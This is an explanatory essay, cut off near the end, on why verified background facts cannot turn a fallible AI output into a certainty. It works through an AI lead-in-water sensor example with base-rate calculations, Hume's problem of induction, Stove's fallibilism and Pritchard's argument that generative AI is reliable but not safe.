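# Whether verified background facts can guarantee the truth of fallible AI outputs

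## What it would mean to guarantee an AI output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, write software, prove theorems and answer factual questions. The good ones are right most of the time, but they are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer tends to look just like a right one. An answer from such a system is a *fallible output*. People who have to act on one often want to support it with true facts about the case, a general principle, or a certificate that the system is reliable. The question is whether any such support can make a probable answer certain.

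Philosophers have worried about a closely related question since 1739, when David Hume asked on what grounds people draw conclusions about what they have not observed from what they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces his argument to the *Treatise of Human Nature*. The vocabulary that developed around his question suits AI outputs well, but "guarantee" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

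### The water-sample example

Suppose a town wants to know which household water samples exceed the legal limit for lead. Residents fill bottles at the tap, a cheap sensor produces a trace of electric current against voltage for each bottle, and an AI system reads the trace and reports whether the sample exceeds the limit. A sample is bad if it actually exceeds the limit and good otherwise. The system flags 99% of bad samples and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. These error rates are invented and are probably lower than a real system's.

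Bozkurt, Haque and colleagues (2025) built a hand-held sensor that estimates the concentration of lead in water, which they describe in *Community-Wide Monitoring of Lead in Drinking Water Distribution Systems*. The sensor holds an electrode at a negative voltage for five minutes so that lead from the water collects on it, then sweeps the voltage upward. As the lead comes off, it produces a peak in the current, which the device uses to estimate the concentration.

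Such traces can give lead readings that are too low or too high. Copper in the water can produce a signal that overlaps the lead peak and hides it. This kind of sensor also doesn't detect lead in solid particles unless acid dissolves them first. Bozkurt and colleagues split one tap sample in two, and the unfiltered half held 12.4 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, while the filtered half held less than 2 ppb. In *Perspective on Electrochemical Lead Detection*, Jacobia and Jones (2026) cite their own earlier test of an electrode that on average registered 138% of the lead in real tap water. At that rate, a sample with 8 ppb would read as 11.

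The example simplifies the legal limit for lead by applying 10 ppb to each sample. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has lowered its "action level" for lead from 15 ppb to 10 ppb, and water systems must comply by November 1, 2027, according to an EPA webinar (2024). *A Data Science Approach to Understanding Residential Water Contamination in Flint* (Chojnacki, Shi and colleagues, 2017) explains that a city takes samples from a range of properties and that the rule applies to the 90th percentile of the results, not to single bottles.

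It also matters that the output is a claim about a sample, not a home. In one house in Andover, Massachusetts, Bozkurt and colleagues found 168.2 ppb in the first litre from the tap and 25.1 ppb in the fifth. Both are bad, but it is easy to see how a first litre could be bad and a fifth good.

### Valid inference, and the other kinds

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they are supposed to support. Premises *guarantee* a conclusion when it cannot be false while they are all true, and an inference whose premises do this is *valid*. Here is one:

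- This sample contains 14 ppb of lead.
- The limit is 10 ppb.
- So this sample exceeds the limit.

Nobody can describe a situation in which the two premises hold and the conclusion fails. Compare:

- The system reports that this sample exceeds the limit.
- So this sample exceeds the limit.

In this situation, the sample contains 8 ppb and the electrode reads high. The premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid, however good the system may be.

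Validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion. If someone misread the laboratory sheet and the sample contains 4 ppb, the inference from "14 ppb" is still valid, but its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* calls an argument *sound* when it is valid and its premises are also true. So even a guarantee in this strict sense holds only if the premises are true, and somebody still has to establish that they are.

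An *inductive inference* goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so that its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose engineers run the system on several thousand samples whose lead content a laboratory has already measured, find that 99% of the reports are true, and conclude that about 99% of next year's reports will be true as well. That is a reasonable thing to conclude. It could still turn out false, for instance if the town changes its water source. (*Inductive fallibilism* is the thesis that inductive inferences are invalid and stay invalid whatever further observations one adds as premises.)

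Using the system on a particular bottle involves a different step, the *statistical syllogism*, which applies a general proportion to a single case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example about olives: most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. The version that matters here is:

- Most reports of this kind are true.
- This is a report of this kind.
- So this report is true.

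Textbooks usually classify the statistical syllogism as induction. The philosopher David Stove used "induction" more narrowly, and his usage is clearer here. In *The Truth and Importance of its Fallibilist Consequence*, a chapter on Hume, he contrasts induction with the inference from "this die is fair and about to be thrown" to "it will not come up four". The premises don't mention past throws, so the inference is not inductive in his sense. It is still invalid, because a fair die can come up four, but as Stove points out, everyone can see that the conclusion is a good bet.

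The statistical syllogism resembles the inference about the die, at least when the 99% figure is given as a premise. In practice, the figure comes from testing. A resident who trusts a report because "the system is 99% accurate" has usually made both inferences without noticing, one from the tested samples to a general rate and another from that rate to the bottle on the kitchen table. Neither inference is valid. The first can fail because the rate may have changed since the tests, and the second can fail even when the rate is right, because this bottle may be an exception.

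Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish deductive arguments, which include valid inferences, from inductive ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys many proposals, all with problems. The distinction matters little here, because we can ask directly whether an inference's premises guarantee its conclusion and, if they don't, how strongly they support it.

### Why a positive report is true only half the time

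The usual measure of that support is *conditional probability*, the probability of one statement given that certain others are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* writes it as P[C | B] = r, meaning that the premises B support the conclusion C to degree r. When B guarantees C, r is 1. For the water system, a resident wants to know the probability that the sample is bad, given that the system has flagged it.

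The two error rates are not enough to work this out. One also needs to know how common bad samples are. Suppose 1% of the town's samples are bad, and take 10,000 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad samples | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good samples | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

The system flags 198 samples, and 99 of them are bad. In probabilities:

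P[bad | flagged] = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 0.5

So a positive report is true half the time. The system catches nearly all of the bad samples, which are rare, and wrongly flags very few of the good samples, which are common. With these numbers, the two quantities in the denominator, true positives and false positives, are equal.

The system is 99% accurate because 9,900 of its 10,000 reports are true (99 correct positives and 9,801 correct negatives). But that figure averages over two kinds of report with very different error rates. Only one of the 9,802 negative reports is wrong, while half of the positive reports are. Accuracy is therefore not the probability that a given report is true. Confusing the two is a common mistake called the *base rate fallacy*, which Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes as giving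 too much weight to the specific details and too little to how common the thing is in general. In its example, 1,000 people take a test for a disease that one of them has, and only one of the 11 positive results is true.

A 1% share is roughly realistic. Among the 317 Massachusetts homes that Bozkurt and colleagues sampled, seven, or 2.2%, had more than 10 ppb of lead in the first litre. The residents had volunteered, so the true share in those towns could be somewhat different. With 2.2% in place of 1%, the same calculation gives 69%. In Flint, Michigan, where corrosive river water had stripped the protective coating from the city's lead pipes, Chojnacki and colleagues found that between 8% and 15% of the homes in a state monitoring programme exceeded the older 15 ppb level during a period in February 2016. A system with the same two error rates at that level would have issued positive reports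 there that were true 90% to 95% of the time. It is doubtful that a real sensor would keep the same error rates in different water, given how copper and particles affect it. On these assumptions, though, positive reports from the same unmodified device would be much more likely to be true in Flint than in the Massachusetts towns.

The calculation also exposes a weakness in the statistical syllogism, because the phrase "reports of this kind" can pick out more than one class. A positive report belongs to the class of all the system's reports, 99% of which are true, and also to the class of its positive reports, half of which are true. Both premises are correct, but they support the same conclusion to different degrees. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the *reference class problem*. Here the narrower class is clearly better, since the resident knows that the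 report is positive and has no reason to ignore that. But the example shows one way in which probable support differs from a guarantee. No added premise can undo a valid inference, whereas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, adding a premise to a probable one can raise the support, lower it or leave it unchanged. Learning that the report was positive lowered the support from 0.99 to 0.5.

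### Two senses of "guarantee"

A manufacturer might sell the system as "guaranteed 99% accurate". This is a *statistical guarantee*, a promise that limits how often errors occur. The phrase is sensible, but "guarantee" has a stricter meaning in logic, where premises guarantee a conclusion only if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. A manufacturer can keep a statistical guarantee even if a particular report from the system is false.

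Regulators routinely rely on statistical guarantees. Jacobia and Jones describe how the EPA recognises test kits for lead paint. A kit undergoes performance analyses of its detection limit and its positive and negative responses, and it must meet the agency's criteria with 95% confidence. The 90th-percentile rule for drinking water is similar, although it limits the share of contaminated samples rather than the share of errors. A city can satisfy the rule even if almost one in ten sampled taps is far above the limit.

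How much this matters depends on who is using the output. A dependable rate may be enough for a utility deciding how many pipes to replace next year, because it deals with thousands of homes. It may not be enough for a parent with one tap and one positive report, who needs to know whether that report is correct.

Anyone offered a statistical guarantee should also check which group the percentage is taken from. "At most 1% of good samples get flagged" and "at most 1% of flagged samples are good" sound alike but are different claims. The water system meets the first limit, yet half of the samples it flags are good, which is fifty times the second limit.

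The two senses can also be confused in a subtler way. The error rates, the share of bad samples, and the assumption that this flagged sample is a random draw from all the flagged ones together entail that the sample has a 50% probability of being bad. But they don't entail the system's output, which was a statement about lead rather than about a probability. Even if better numbers entailed a probability of 99.9%, the statement about lead would still not follow.

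### What one might add, and what one might do

If the parent with the positive report wants more assurance, one option is to collect background facts. A *background fact* is a true statement about the case or its setting, established independently of the output, such as the year the house was built, the material of the pipe that connects it to the main, or the share of bad samples in the town. Chojnacki and colleagues combined 71 features of properties and neighbourhoods in Flint and found that a home's attributes weakly predicted elevated lead. Houses from the 1950s and later had clearly lower levels on average than those from the early 1900s. Chojnacki and colleagues also warn that the city's pipe records, which survived partly on some 45,000 index cards, were not always accurate. An entry on a card therefore doesn't count as a background fact until someone has confirmed it.

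The parent could instead ask about the system. A *meta-level assurance* is a statement about the system or its evidence, rather than about the subject of the output. Examples are "This system is 99% accurate" and "the EPA has recognised this kit". The 50% calculation combined a fact about the town, the share of bad samples, with two assurances about the system, its error rates.

The parent could instead have the output itself checked. Bozkurt and colleagues had a certified laboratory verify their own results whenever they detected lead above the action level. People use cheap sensors because a laboratory needs large instruments and trained operators and typically takes one to two weeks to report. The laboratory measures how much lead is in the water, which is what the output was supposed to report. This measurement adds no premise about the house or the system's record, and its result would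 be the same even if a coin toss had produced the original report. A *checker* is a procedure that examines an output directly and accepts or rejects it, whatever produced it.

The laboratory has to measure the same water that the report was about. A second bottle from the same tap is a poor substitute because lead levels vary so much from one draw to the next. In Flint's voluntary testing programme, Chojnacki and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.465 between a home's first and second samples (on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean perfect agreement). Even if the second bottle is clean, the report on the first may still have been true.

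## Why adding true facts leaves the output only probable

Background facts can greatly change the 50% for the parent with a positive report, but no number of them can turn it into a guarantee. The reason goes back to Hume's argument about induction.

### Hume's argument, step by step

Hume's stock example is a flame. All of the many flames that people have observed were hot, and this is a flame, so this is hot. He also discusses ships. Nearly all of the ships that people have watched leave port came back safely, and this ship is leaving port, so it will come back safely. Stove adapts both examples in *Its Structure and Content*, a chapter of his book *Probability and Hume's Inductive Scepticism* (1973). The ships are the better model for an AI system, because their record includes some losses:

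- Nearly all of the system's reports that a laboratory has checked were true.
- This is another of its reports.
- So this report is true.

In Stove's reconstruction, Hume starts by claiming that such inferences are invalid as they stand. To make the one about the flame valid, one has to add a premise that unobserved flames resemble observed ones, at least in being hot. Stove calls this premise the Resemblance Thesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a similar principle the "Uniformity Principle". Stove suggests that the weakest of the thesis's many versions is perhaps the conditional that if every flame so far was hot and here is another one, then it is hot too.

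A system with known errors needs that single-case version. Even if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones, so that nearly all of them are true, this report could be one of the exceptions. A general resemblance was enough for Hume's flames because they had no exceptions, but it isn't enough for ships or AI systems.

The next step is that the Resemblance Thesis is *contingent*, which means that it could be true or false depending on how the world happens to be. There is no contradiction in describing a world where tomorrow's flames are cold, or one where the system's error rate triples next week. Contingent statements don't follow from necessary truths, such as those of logic and arithmetic, so nobody can prove the thesis from logic alone. (Hume leaves the principle about necessary truths unstated in this argument, as Stove points out in *Its Suppressed Premisses*, although he asserts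 it often enough elsewhere.)

The "no-free-lunch" theorems in machine learning are a formal counterpart of this step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses them as a version of Hume's point. If we give equal weight to every logically possible sequence of future events, any learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half on new cases. An algorithm does better only if its built-in assumptions suit its domain, and logic doesn't supply those assumptions.

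The remaining option, observation, cannot establish the Resemblance Thesis without circular reasoning. An engineer might argue that every new batch of samples so far has resembled the previous ones, so the next batch will too. But this is another inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it is valid only if the engineer adds the Resemblance Thesis as a premise, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

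It follows that no further observation e2 will make the original inference from evidence e1 to conclusion h valid. If e2 did, then e2 alone would entail "if e1, then h". But that conditional is the Resemblance Thesis in its weakest form, and observations don't entail it.

This result is inductive fallibilism, and Stove puts it into a formula in *Its Further Interpretation and Generalization*. In the notation used above for conditional probability, and leaving out a term for logical truths that makes no difference to the values, it reads:

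P[h | e1] < 1, and P[h | e1 & e2] < 1

for every inductive inference from e1 to h and every observational e2. The probability here is a logical one. *Chiefly on Statements of Logical Probability* explains it as the degree of belief in the conclusion that a completely rational person would have if they knew the premises and nothing else influenced them. Valid inferences get the value 1. The formula is a very weak claim, since it excludes only that one value. A probability of 0.5 satisfies it, and so does 0.999999.

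### Applying the formula to a report

For the parent, h is "this sample exceeds the limit". The first evidence, e1, is the system's flag on the sample and the laboratory's record of how earlier reports turned out. The second, e2, is a long list of observations: the house dates from 1920, a plumber inspected the pipe and found that it is lead, and three neighbours had samples over the limit last month.

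All of this could be true while the bottle holds 8 ppb. Someone may have run the tap for several minutes before filling it. If the parent remembers that nobody did, they can add that to the list. A mineral coating inside the pipe may also keep most of the lead out of the water, but a plumber could check and find bare metal. Each new fact rules out one or more ways the report could be false, so the report becomes more probable. But everything on the list would still be consistent with a different amount of lead in this bottle.

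Stove's historical example is Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation. From about 1700 to 1900, he writes in *The Truth and Importance of its Fallibilist Consequence*, their successes convinced almost every informed person that they were exactly and universally true. As late as 1876, the writer of a manual of inductive logic, whom Stove quotes in *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*, could hardly imagine scientists calling the best-established generalisations of mechanics merely very probable. Einstein then convinced most people competent to judge that some of Newton's generalisations were false. The earlier observations in their favour were still true. Two centuries of such observations had made the theory look better and better, but they had not made the inference to it valid.

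Stove thinks people make a similar mistake all the time without any theory. After seeing many hot flames, nobody treats the heat of the next one as merely probable. As a rough test, he suggests asking how willing you are to put your hand into it. This confidence is sensible, but the inference behind it is still invalid. Someone who has seen an AI system give several hundred correct answers in a row may well feel just as sure of the next one, on much less evidence.

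### How far facts move the probability

The invalidity of an inference doesn't make additions to it pointless. Suppose the parent learns that the house belongs to a group in which half of all samples are bad, and that the system's error rates are the same for this group as for the town. Out of 10,000 samples from such houses, 5,000 are bad, and the system flags 4,950 of them. It also flags 50 of the 5,000 good ones. So the probability that this sample is bad, given the report and the fact about the house, is

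P[bad | flagged, group] = 4,950 / (4,950 + 50) = 0.99.

One fact about the house has raised the probability from 50% to 99%.

Then the parent learns that the sensor sat in a hot car before the test, and that heat of this kind raises its false alarms from 1% of good samples to 20%, while it still catches 99% of the bad ones. The system now flags 1,000 of the 5,000 good samples, and the probability falls:

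P[bad | flagged, group, heat] = 4,950 / (4,950 + 1,000) ≈ 0.83.

| What the parent knows besides the report | Bad samples flagged per 10,000 | Good samples flagged per 10,000 | Probability that the report is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the town's rates | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| House is in the half-bad group | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| Same group, overheated sensor | 4,950 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Overheated sensor, group unknown | 99 | 1,980 | 5% |

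The last row shows how much the effect of a fact depends on what else one knows. For a parent in the half-bad group, learning about the heat lowers the probability that the positive report is correct from 99% to 83%, which probably wouldn't change what they do about the tap. For a parent who knows only the town's rates, it lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%, so the report is almost certainly a false alarm. A parent who learns both facts ends up with the same probability whichever they learn first.

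After a flag, the odds that the sample is bad equal the odds before the flag multiplied by a factor. That factor is the probability of a flag if the sample is bad, divided by the probability of a flag if it is good. For the normal sensor, the factor is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. In the town as a whole, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag makes them even. In the half-bad group, they start even, and a flag makes them 99 to 1. For the overheated sensor, the factor is only 0.99 / 0.20 = 4.95, so a flag in the half-bad group makes the odds 4.95 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

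Each further fact multiplies the odds. Suppose the sensor was cool after all, and the parent finds two more facts, each ten times as likely if the sample is bad as if it is good. The first raises the odds that the sample is bad from 99 to 1 up to 990 to 1, and the second raises them to 9,900 to 1, or about 99.99%. The factor for the second fact has to take the first into account, since facts about two neighbours on the same old main are partly the same evidence. The odds can keep growing as the parent finds more facts, but multiplying by finite factors never makes them certain. Certainty would require a fact that had no chance of being true if the sample were good.

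These calculations assume more than the parent has observed. "Half of all samples from such houses are bad" covers untested bottles, including this one, so strictly it isn't an observation. An observation would be something like "of 400 tested samples from such houses, 200 were bad". The same goes for the sensor's 20% rate in the heat. Even with these rates as premises, the parent's inference is still invalid.

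An unbroken record also leaves the next outcome only probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who draws balls from an urn, puts each one back and wants to predict the next colour. If every proportion of white balls was equally probable at the outset, then after n white balls in N draws the probability that the next is white is (n + 1) / (N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 white balls in 100 draws, this is 101/102, or about 0.99. After 10,000 in 10,000, it is about 0.9999. The rule also assumes that the draws are independent and that the urn's contents don't change, assumptions that may well not hold for a water supply.

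### Why nothing weakens a valid inference

By contrast, "this sample exceeds the limit" follows from "this sample contains 14 ppb" and "the limit is 10 ppb". It still follows if we add that the house is new, the pipes are plastic, the sensor overheated and the system has been wrong all week.

Stove distinguishes valid inferences from all others as the only ones whose logical probability stays the same whatever one adds to the premises. An invalid inference can't have this property because its premises allow the conclusion to be false. Adding the premise that the conclusion is false lowers the probability to zero.

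To test whether some collection of facts guarantees an output, one can ask whether learning anything else consistent with those facts would make the output less likely to be true. If so, the facts don't guarantee it. The hot car was such a fact for the parent, so the 99% figure was not a guarantee, even though it was correct given what the parent knew at the time.

### Observations that have to be left out

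In his formula, Stove uses "observational" for reports of actual or possible experiences, past or present. Read literally, this includes the report "someone has observed that this very sample exceeds the limit". If e2 is that report, the premises entail h, and the second half of the formula is false.

Stove's own definition of induction suggests the repair. An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and once someone has observed how much lead the sample contains, it is no longer an unobserved case. So e2 has to be about something else, such as other samples, the house, the weather or the system's record. (How close a laboratory reading comes to observing the lead content is a further matter.)

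This restriction doesn't make the formula trivial, because it excludes observations based on what they are about, rather than on whether they entail h. If the rule were to leave out any e2 that entails h, the formula would mean only that premises which don't entail h don't entail it. With the actual restriction, it means that no quantity of facts about pipes, neighbours and past reports fixes the lead content of this bottle, and the history of Newtonian physics shows that people have denied claims like this. The boundary is a bit blurred. If the parent filled the bottle from a jug, and someone had observed the lead content of the well-mixed water in the jug, it would be odd to insist that the bottle was an unobserved case.

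The case where e2 contradicts e1 is also excluded, because the two together would entail everything, including h. This can't happen with background facts, because they and the statement that the system issued its report are all true, and true statements don't contradict each other.

### Probability 1 without a guarantee

A second difficulty, with the "< 1", is that Stove treats "valid" and "has probability 1" as equivalent. Premises that guarantee a conclusion always give it probability 1, but when there are infinitely many possibilities, premises can give a conclusion probability 1 without guaranteeing it.

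Suppose the lead content of a sample could be any real number between 0 and 20 ppb, with the probability spread evenly over the range. The probability that it is *exactly* 10 ppb is zero, so the probability that it is something other than 10 is 1. Yet the premises still allow it to be exactly 10.

Stove relies on the principle that no contingent statement has probability 1 on logical truths alone, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "regularity". In a footnote to *Chiefly on Statements of Logical Probability*, Stove concedes that Carnap strictly confines this requirement to languages with names for only finitely many individuals, so the formula isn't quite general. This seems to do little damage to the claim that inductive inferences are invalid, because validity depends on whether the conclusion *can* be false when the premises are true, which can be asked without using probabilities.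 In the finite cases that matter here, such as one bottle or 10,000 reports, an inference is valid exactly when its premises give its conclusion probability 1, provided each possible outcome has a positive probability. But a calculation that ends in "probability 1" is not by itself proof of a guarantee, and one would have to check whether it involved an infinite set of possibilities.

### Fallibilism without scepticism

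On Stove's reading, Hume went much further and concluded that inductive inferences are unreasonable, so that the evidence gives us no more reason to believe the conclusion than we had without it. In symbols, P[h | e] = P[h] for every inductive inference from e to h. If that were right, the parent's report and the facts about the house would be worthless as evidence.

Fallibilism doesn't imply this. Stove argues that Hume needed a further premise, deductivism, on which only valid arguments are good ones. If inductive inferences are all invalid, and invalid inferences give no support at all, then scepticism follows. (Other deductivists avoid the sceptical conclusion by supplying a missing premise that makes the inference valid.)

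But the version of deductivism that Hume needs is hard to believe. The conclusion "this throw will not come up four" has a probability of 5/6 if the premise is that the die is fair, and 1/10 if the premise is that someone has loaded the die to come up four nine times in ten. Both inferences are invalid. If neither premise gave any support, both probabilities would equal the probability on no evidence, and therefore each other. So an invalid inference can be strong or weak, and one has to check which it is.

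Stove also claims to have a proof that scepticism is false, which he credits to von Thun and sets out in *The Falsity of Its Sceptical Conclusion*. Let a be "the first bottle is bad" and b "the second bottle is bad". By the multiplication rule,

P[a & b] = P[a] × P[a & b | a].

If P[a] is less than 1 and P[a & b] is more than 0, then P[a & b | a] is larger than P[a & b]. For example, finding that the first of two bottles is bad makes it more probable that both are. Stove counts the step from a to "a & b" as an inductive inference, so evidence makes a difference in at least one inductive inference, and scepticism is false.

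The proof is correct, but it shows less than Stove wants. Suppose two bottles each have an independent 1% chance of being bad. The probability that both are bad is 0.01%, and it rises to 1% once we know that the first is bad. But the second bottle's chance of being bad is still 1%. The increase came entirely from the half of the conclusion we had already observed. A sceptic who claims only that observed cases are no evidence about *unobserved* ones can therefore accept the whole proof. Stove quotes Karl Popper as holding roughly that view.

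The case for fallibilism without scepticism rests mainly on rejecting deductivism. On Stove's account, Hume's argument for scepticism depends on deductivism, so rejecting deductivism blocks the argument. This doesn't show that anyone has good grounds for the 99% or the 1%, and someone who doubts that they do may have other arguments.

Scholars also disagree about whether Stove interprets Hume correctly. Millican, in *Hume, Induction*, objects that if Hume had thought only demonstrative evidence counted, he would have had no reason to spend a whole stage of his argument on whether a merely probable argument could support the principle that nature is uniform. Millican adds that John Locke had already said we lack certain knowledge of most of what we act on, so Hume's conclusion must have been more disturbing than fallibilism. Both points may well be correct, and they affect how one should read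 Hume, but neither undermines fallibilism. If anything, the point about Locke suggests that fallibilism needed less argument than Stove supposed.

### When one already knows the answer

The strongest rival to this whole way of thinking comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that a person's evidence is everything that the person knows, and nothing else. This sounds harmless, but it changes the calculation. So far, the parent's evidence has consisted of the report and the facts about the house, and the lead content of the sample was something to infer from them. Suppose instead that the parent has come to *know*, on the basis of the report and the facts, that the sample is bad. Then "the sample is bad" is itself part of the parent's evidence. The probability of a statement, given evidence that includes it, is 1:

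P[h | e & h] = 1.

On this view, a known output has probability 1, even if it came from a fallible system.

This view has some appeal, because people who know something don't usually treat it as merely probable. Someone who knows that their tap water is contaminated will cite that as a reason to buy a filter, without rechecking the sensor's error rates each time. It would also be strange if the evidence could include only sensor traces and index cards, and never facts about water.

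Williamson's view is still consistent with Stove's formula. The inference from the report and the background facts to h remains invalid and has the same probability as before. The probability of 1 comes from adding h to the premises, and the inference from h to h is valid. It isn't necessarily permanent either, because Williamson allows that people can lose knowledge when they learn something new. If the parent finds out about the hot car, they may no longer know that the sample is bad. In that case, h drops out of their evidence and its probability falls below 1 again.

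The main reply is that all of this presupposes the knowledge in question. Two parents in identical houses could have identical positive reports and the same background facts, while one bottle holds 14 ppb and the other 8. The second parent can't know that the sample is bad, because it isn't. The first parent may know it. If so, the probability that the sample is bad is 1 for the first parent and less than 1 for the second, yet neither can point to anything that the other lacks. Williamson would accept this, since he thinks that people aren't always in a position to tell what they know. But his view is of little help to a parent who wants more assurance. They would first have to find out which position they were in, which amounts to finding out whether the output is true.

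### Whether trusting an AI system can give knowledge

Williamson's view also raises the question of whether anyone can come to know something just by trusting an AI system. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that they can't with generative AI, the kind that writes text in answer to questions. He grants that such systems are reliable, meaning very probably right, but objects that they aren't *safe*. He calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur, and he thinks knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false.

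Pritchard describes cases where something is reliable but not safe, although the two usually go together. Few people would trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail on every jump. Similarly, someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost, based only on the long odds, is almost certainly right but doesn't know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. They can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

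Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the faulty parachute. It sometimes invents facts, and even sources to support them. It can describe one image correctly and get another badly wrong, even when the two look identical to a person. It usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user points it out, which Pritchard takes as a sign that accuracy was never essential to its standard for a good answer. Its errors are therefore unlike those of an expert who tries to get things right and sometimes fails. Its answers are usually true, but they could always easily have been false.

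If Pritchard is right, an answer that someone simply trusts never becomes part of their evidence in Williamson's sense, so it can't get probability 1 that way. Pritchard doesn't rule out learning from AI systems. Someone who checks the answer has another basis for believing it, and that basis may be safe.

*Reliabilists* would disagree, because they hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. A system that is right often enough can therefore be a source of knowledge. They can also respond to the parachute example. If the parachute is on the brink of failing every time, slightly different wind or packing ought to make it fail much more often. On their view, a 99% record from one set of jumps doesn't show that the parachute is reliable, because reliability depends on how it would perform across the conditions it might meet. Pritchard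 acknowledges in a note that philosophers have defended readings of "reliable" on which it implies safety, citing a 2015 paper by S. O. Palermos. He is sceptical of these readings but sets them aside because he is concerned only with reliability as a matter of probability.

The lottery case is harder for reliabilists to explain. Someone who concludes from the long odds that a ticket will lose is right millions of times for each time they are wrong, yet most people still wouldn't call that conclusion knowledge. A reliabilist can insist that it is knowledge, or tighten the definition of reliability to exclude such cases. The second option seems more plausible, but it brings reliabilism very close to Pritchard's view.

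The weakest step in Pritchard's argument is probably the one from "sometimes dramatically false" to "could easily be false" in every case. Safety can vary between the outputs of a single system. If the water system flags a sample at 10.1 ppb, a little noise in the trace could easily have reversed the report, but reversing a report at 168 ppb would take much more. Similarly, a chatbot might invent references on an obscure topic yet give the correct boiling point of water however the question is phrased. True answers are probably not all safe or all unsafe, and Pritchard gives no error rates that would settle how often they could easily have been false.

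Even a safe belief, one that could not easily be false, is not guaranteed to be true. On Pritchard's account, a reader can know from a respected newspaper that their lottery ticket has lost, although the printed numbers don't guarantee it because such newspapers occasionally contain misprints.

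## Adding a general premise that makes the inference valid

Facts about pipes and neighbours don't make the parent's inference valid, but adding the premise "If the system flagged this sample, the sample exceeds the limit" does, because that premise and the report together entail the conclusion. A *bridging premise* is one that makes the inference to an output's truth valid when added to the report of the output and the background facts. (Stove's Resemblance Thesis played the same role in Hume's flame example.) Anyone can write a bridging premise for any output, true or false, so the important question is how much reason there is to believe the premise.

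### Why the premise is no more probable than the output

Let e be the report and the background facts, h the output, and b a bridging premise. Suppose that e gives the output probability r, so P[h | e] = r. Since e and b together guarantee h, every possible situation in which e and b are both true is one in which h is true as well. So, among the situations where e is true, the ones where b is true are all included in the ones where h is true. They can't be more probable than the group that includes them:

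P[b | e] ≤ P[h | e] = r.

For the parent in the half-bad group, r is 0.99, so no bridging premise can be more than 99% probable on the same evidence, whether a claim about this bottle or a law of electrochemistry. For a parent who knows only the town's rates, the limit is 50%.

The weakest bridging premise is "if the system says so here, it is so", read as false only when e is true and h is false. Every other bridging premise also rules out that case, and so entails this one. Given e, the conditional is true exactly when h is, so its probability is r. The parent who adds it replaces an inference that has a 1% chance of leading them to a false conclusion with a valid inference from a premise that has a 1% chance of being false.

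It is easy to overestimate the premise's probability by calculating it too early. Before the test, the conditional is 99.01% probable, because it is false only if a sample from the town is both good and flagged, which happens to 99 samples in 10,000. Once the system flags the sample, the probability drops to 50%. It was high beforehand mainly because the system probably wouldn't flag the sample, and a conditional this weak counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.

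The bound can also reveal an inconsistency. Suppose the parent is 99.9% sure that the system never flags good samples from houses like theirs, but only 99% sure that this flag is right. They can't reasonably keep both figures, but the bound doesn't determine which one to change. If they have good grounds for the principle, they should be surer of the flag; otherwise, they should be less sure of the principle.

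### One report and a hundred

People who want to defend an output usually reach for something more general than a conditional about one bottle, such as "all positive reports from houses like this are true". Take 100 such reports, including the parent's, each of them 99% probable. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

The general premise is 37% probable, while the output it is supposed to support is 99% probable. With 1,000 reports, the premise's probability falls to about 0.004%.

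The 37% figure assumes that errors in the reports are independent. If the only source of error is a faulty batch of electrodes, which has a 1% chance of having spoiled all 100 reports together, then the general premise "all 100 are true" is 99% probable. If exactly one report is false and nobody knows which, the premise is certainly false. Each report is 99% probable in all three cases, so the probability of a single report doesn't determine the probability of the general premise.

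A weaker premise is more probable, but it no longer makes the inference valid. If errors are independent, "at least 97 of the 100 reports are true" is about 98% probable. But it allows up to three false reports, and the parent's could be one of them.

### What separate evidence adds

None of this means that looking for evidence for a bridging premise is a waste of time. Suppose that 4% of the sensors have a worn electrode, that worn electrodes cause 40 of the 50 false alarms per 10,000 samples in the half-bad group, and that they catch bad samples as well as the others do. The parent has a technician look at the electrode, and it isn't worn. Of the 4,950 bad samples that the system flags, 96%, or 4,752, come from sensors with sound electrodes, along with only 10 of the good ones. So

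P[bad | flagged, group, sound electrode] = 4,752 / (4,752 + 10) ≈ 0.998.

The inspection raised the probability of the weakest bridging premise, and of the output, from 99% to 99.8%. A parent who had the electrode inspected but had never heard of bridging premises would also be at 99.8%. If the parent only added "the electrode is sound" to the argument, without having anyone check, the probability would still be 99%.

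### How much uncertainty a valid inference passes on

Real arguments usually have several uncertain premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams gave a simple rule for them. Call one minus the probability of a statement its *uncertainty*. In a valid inference, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + … + u(premise n).

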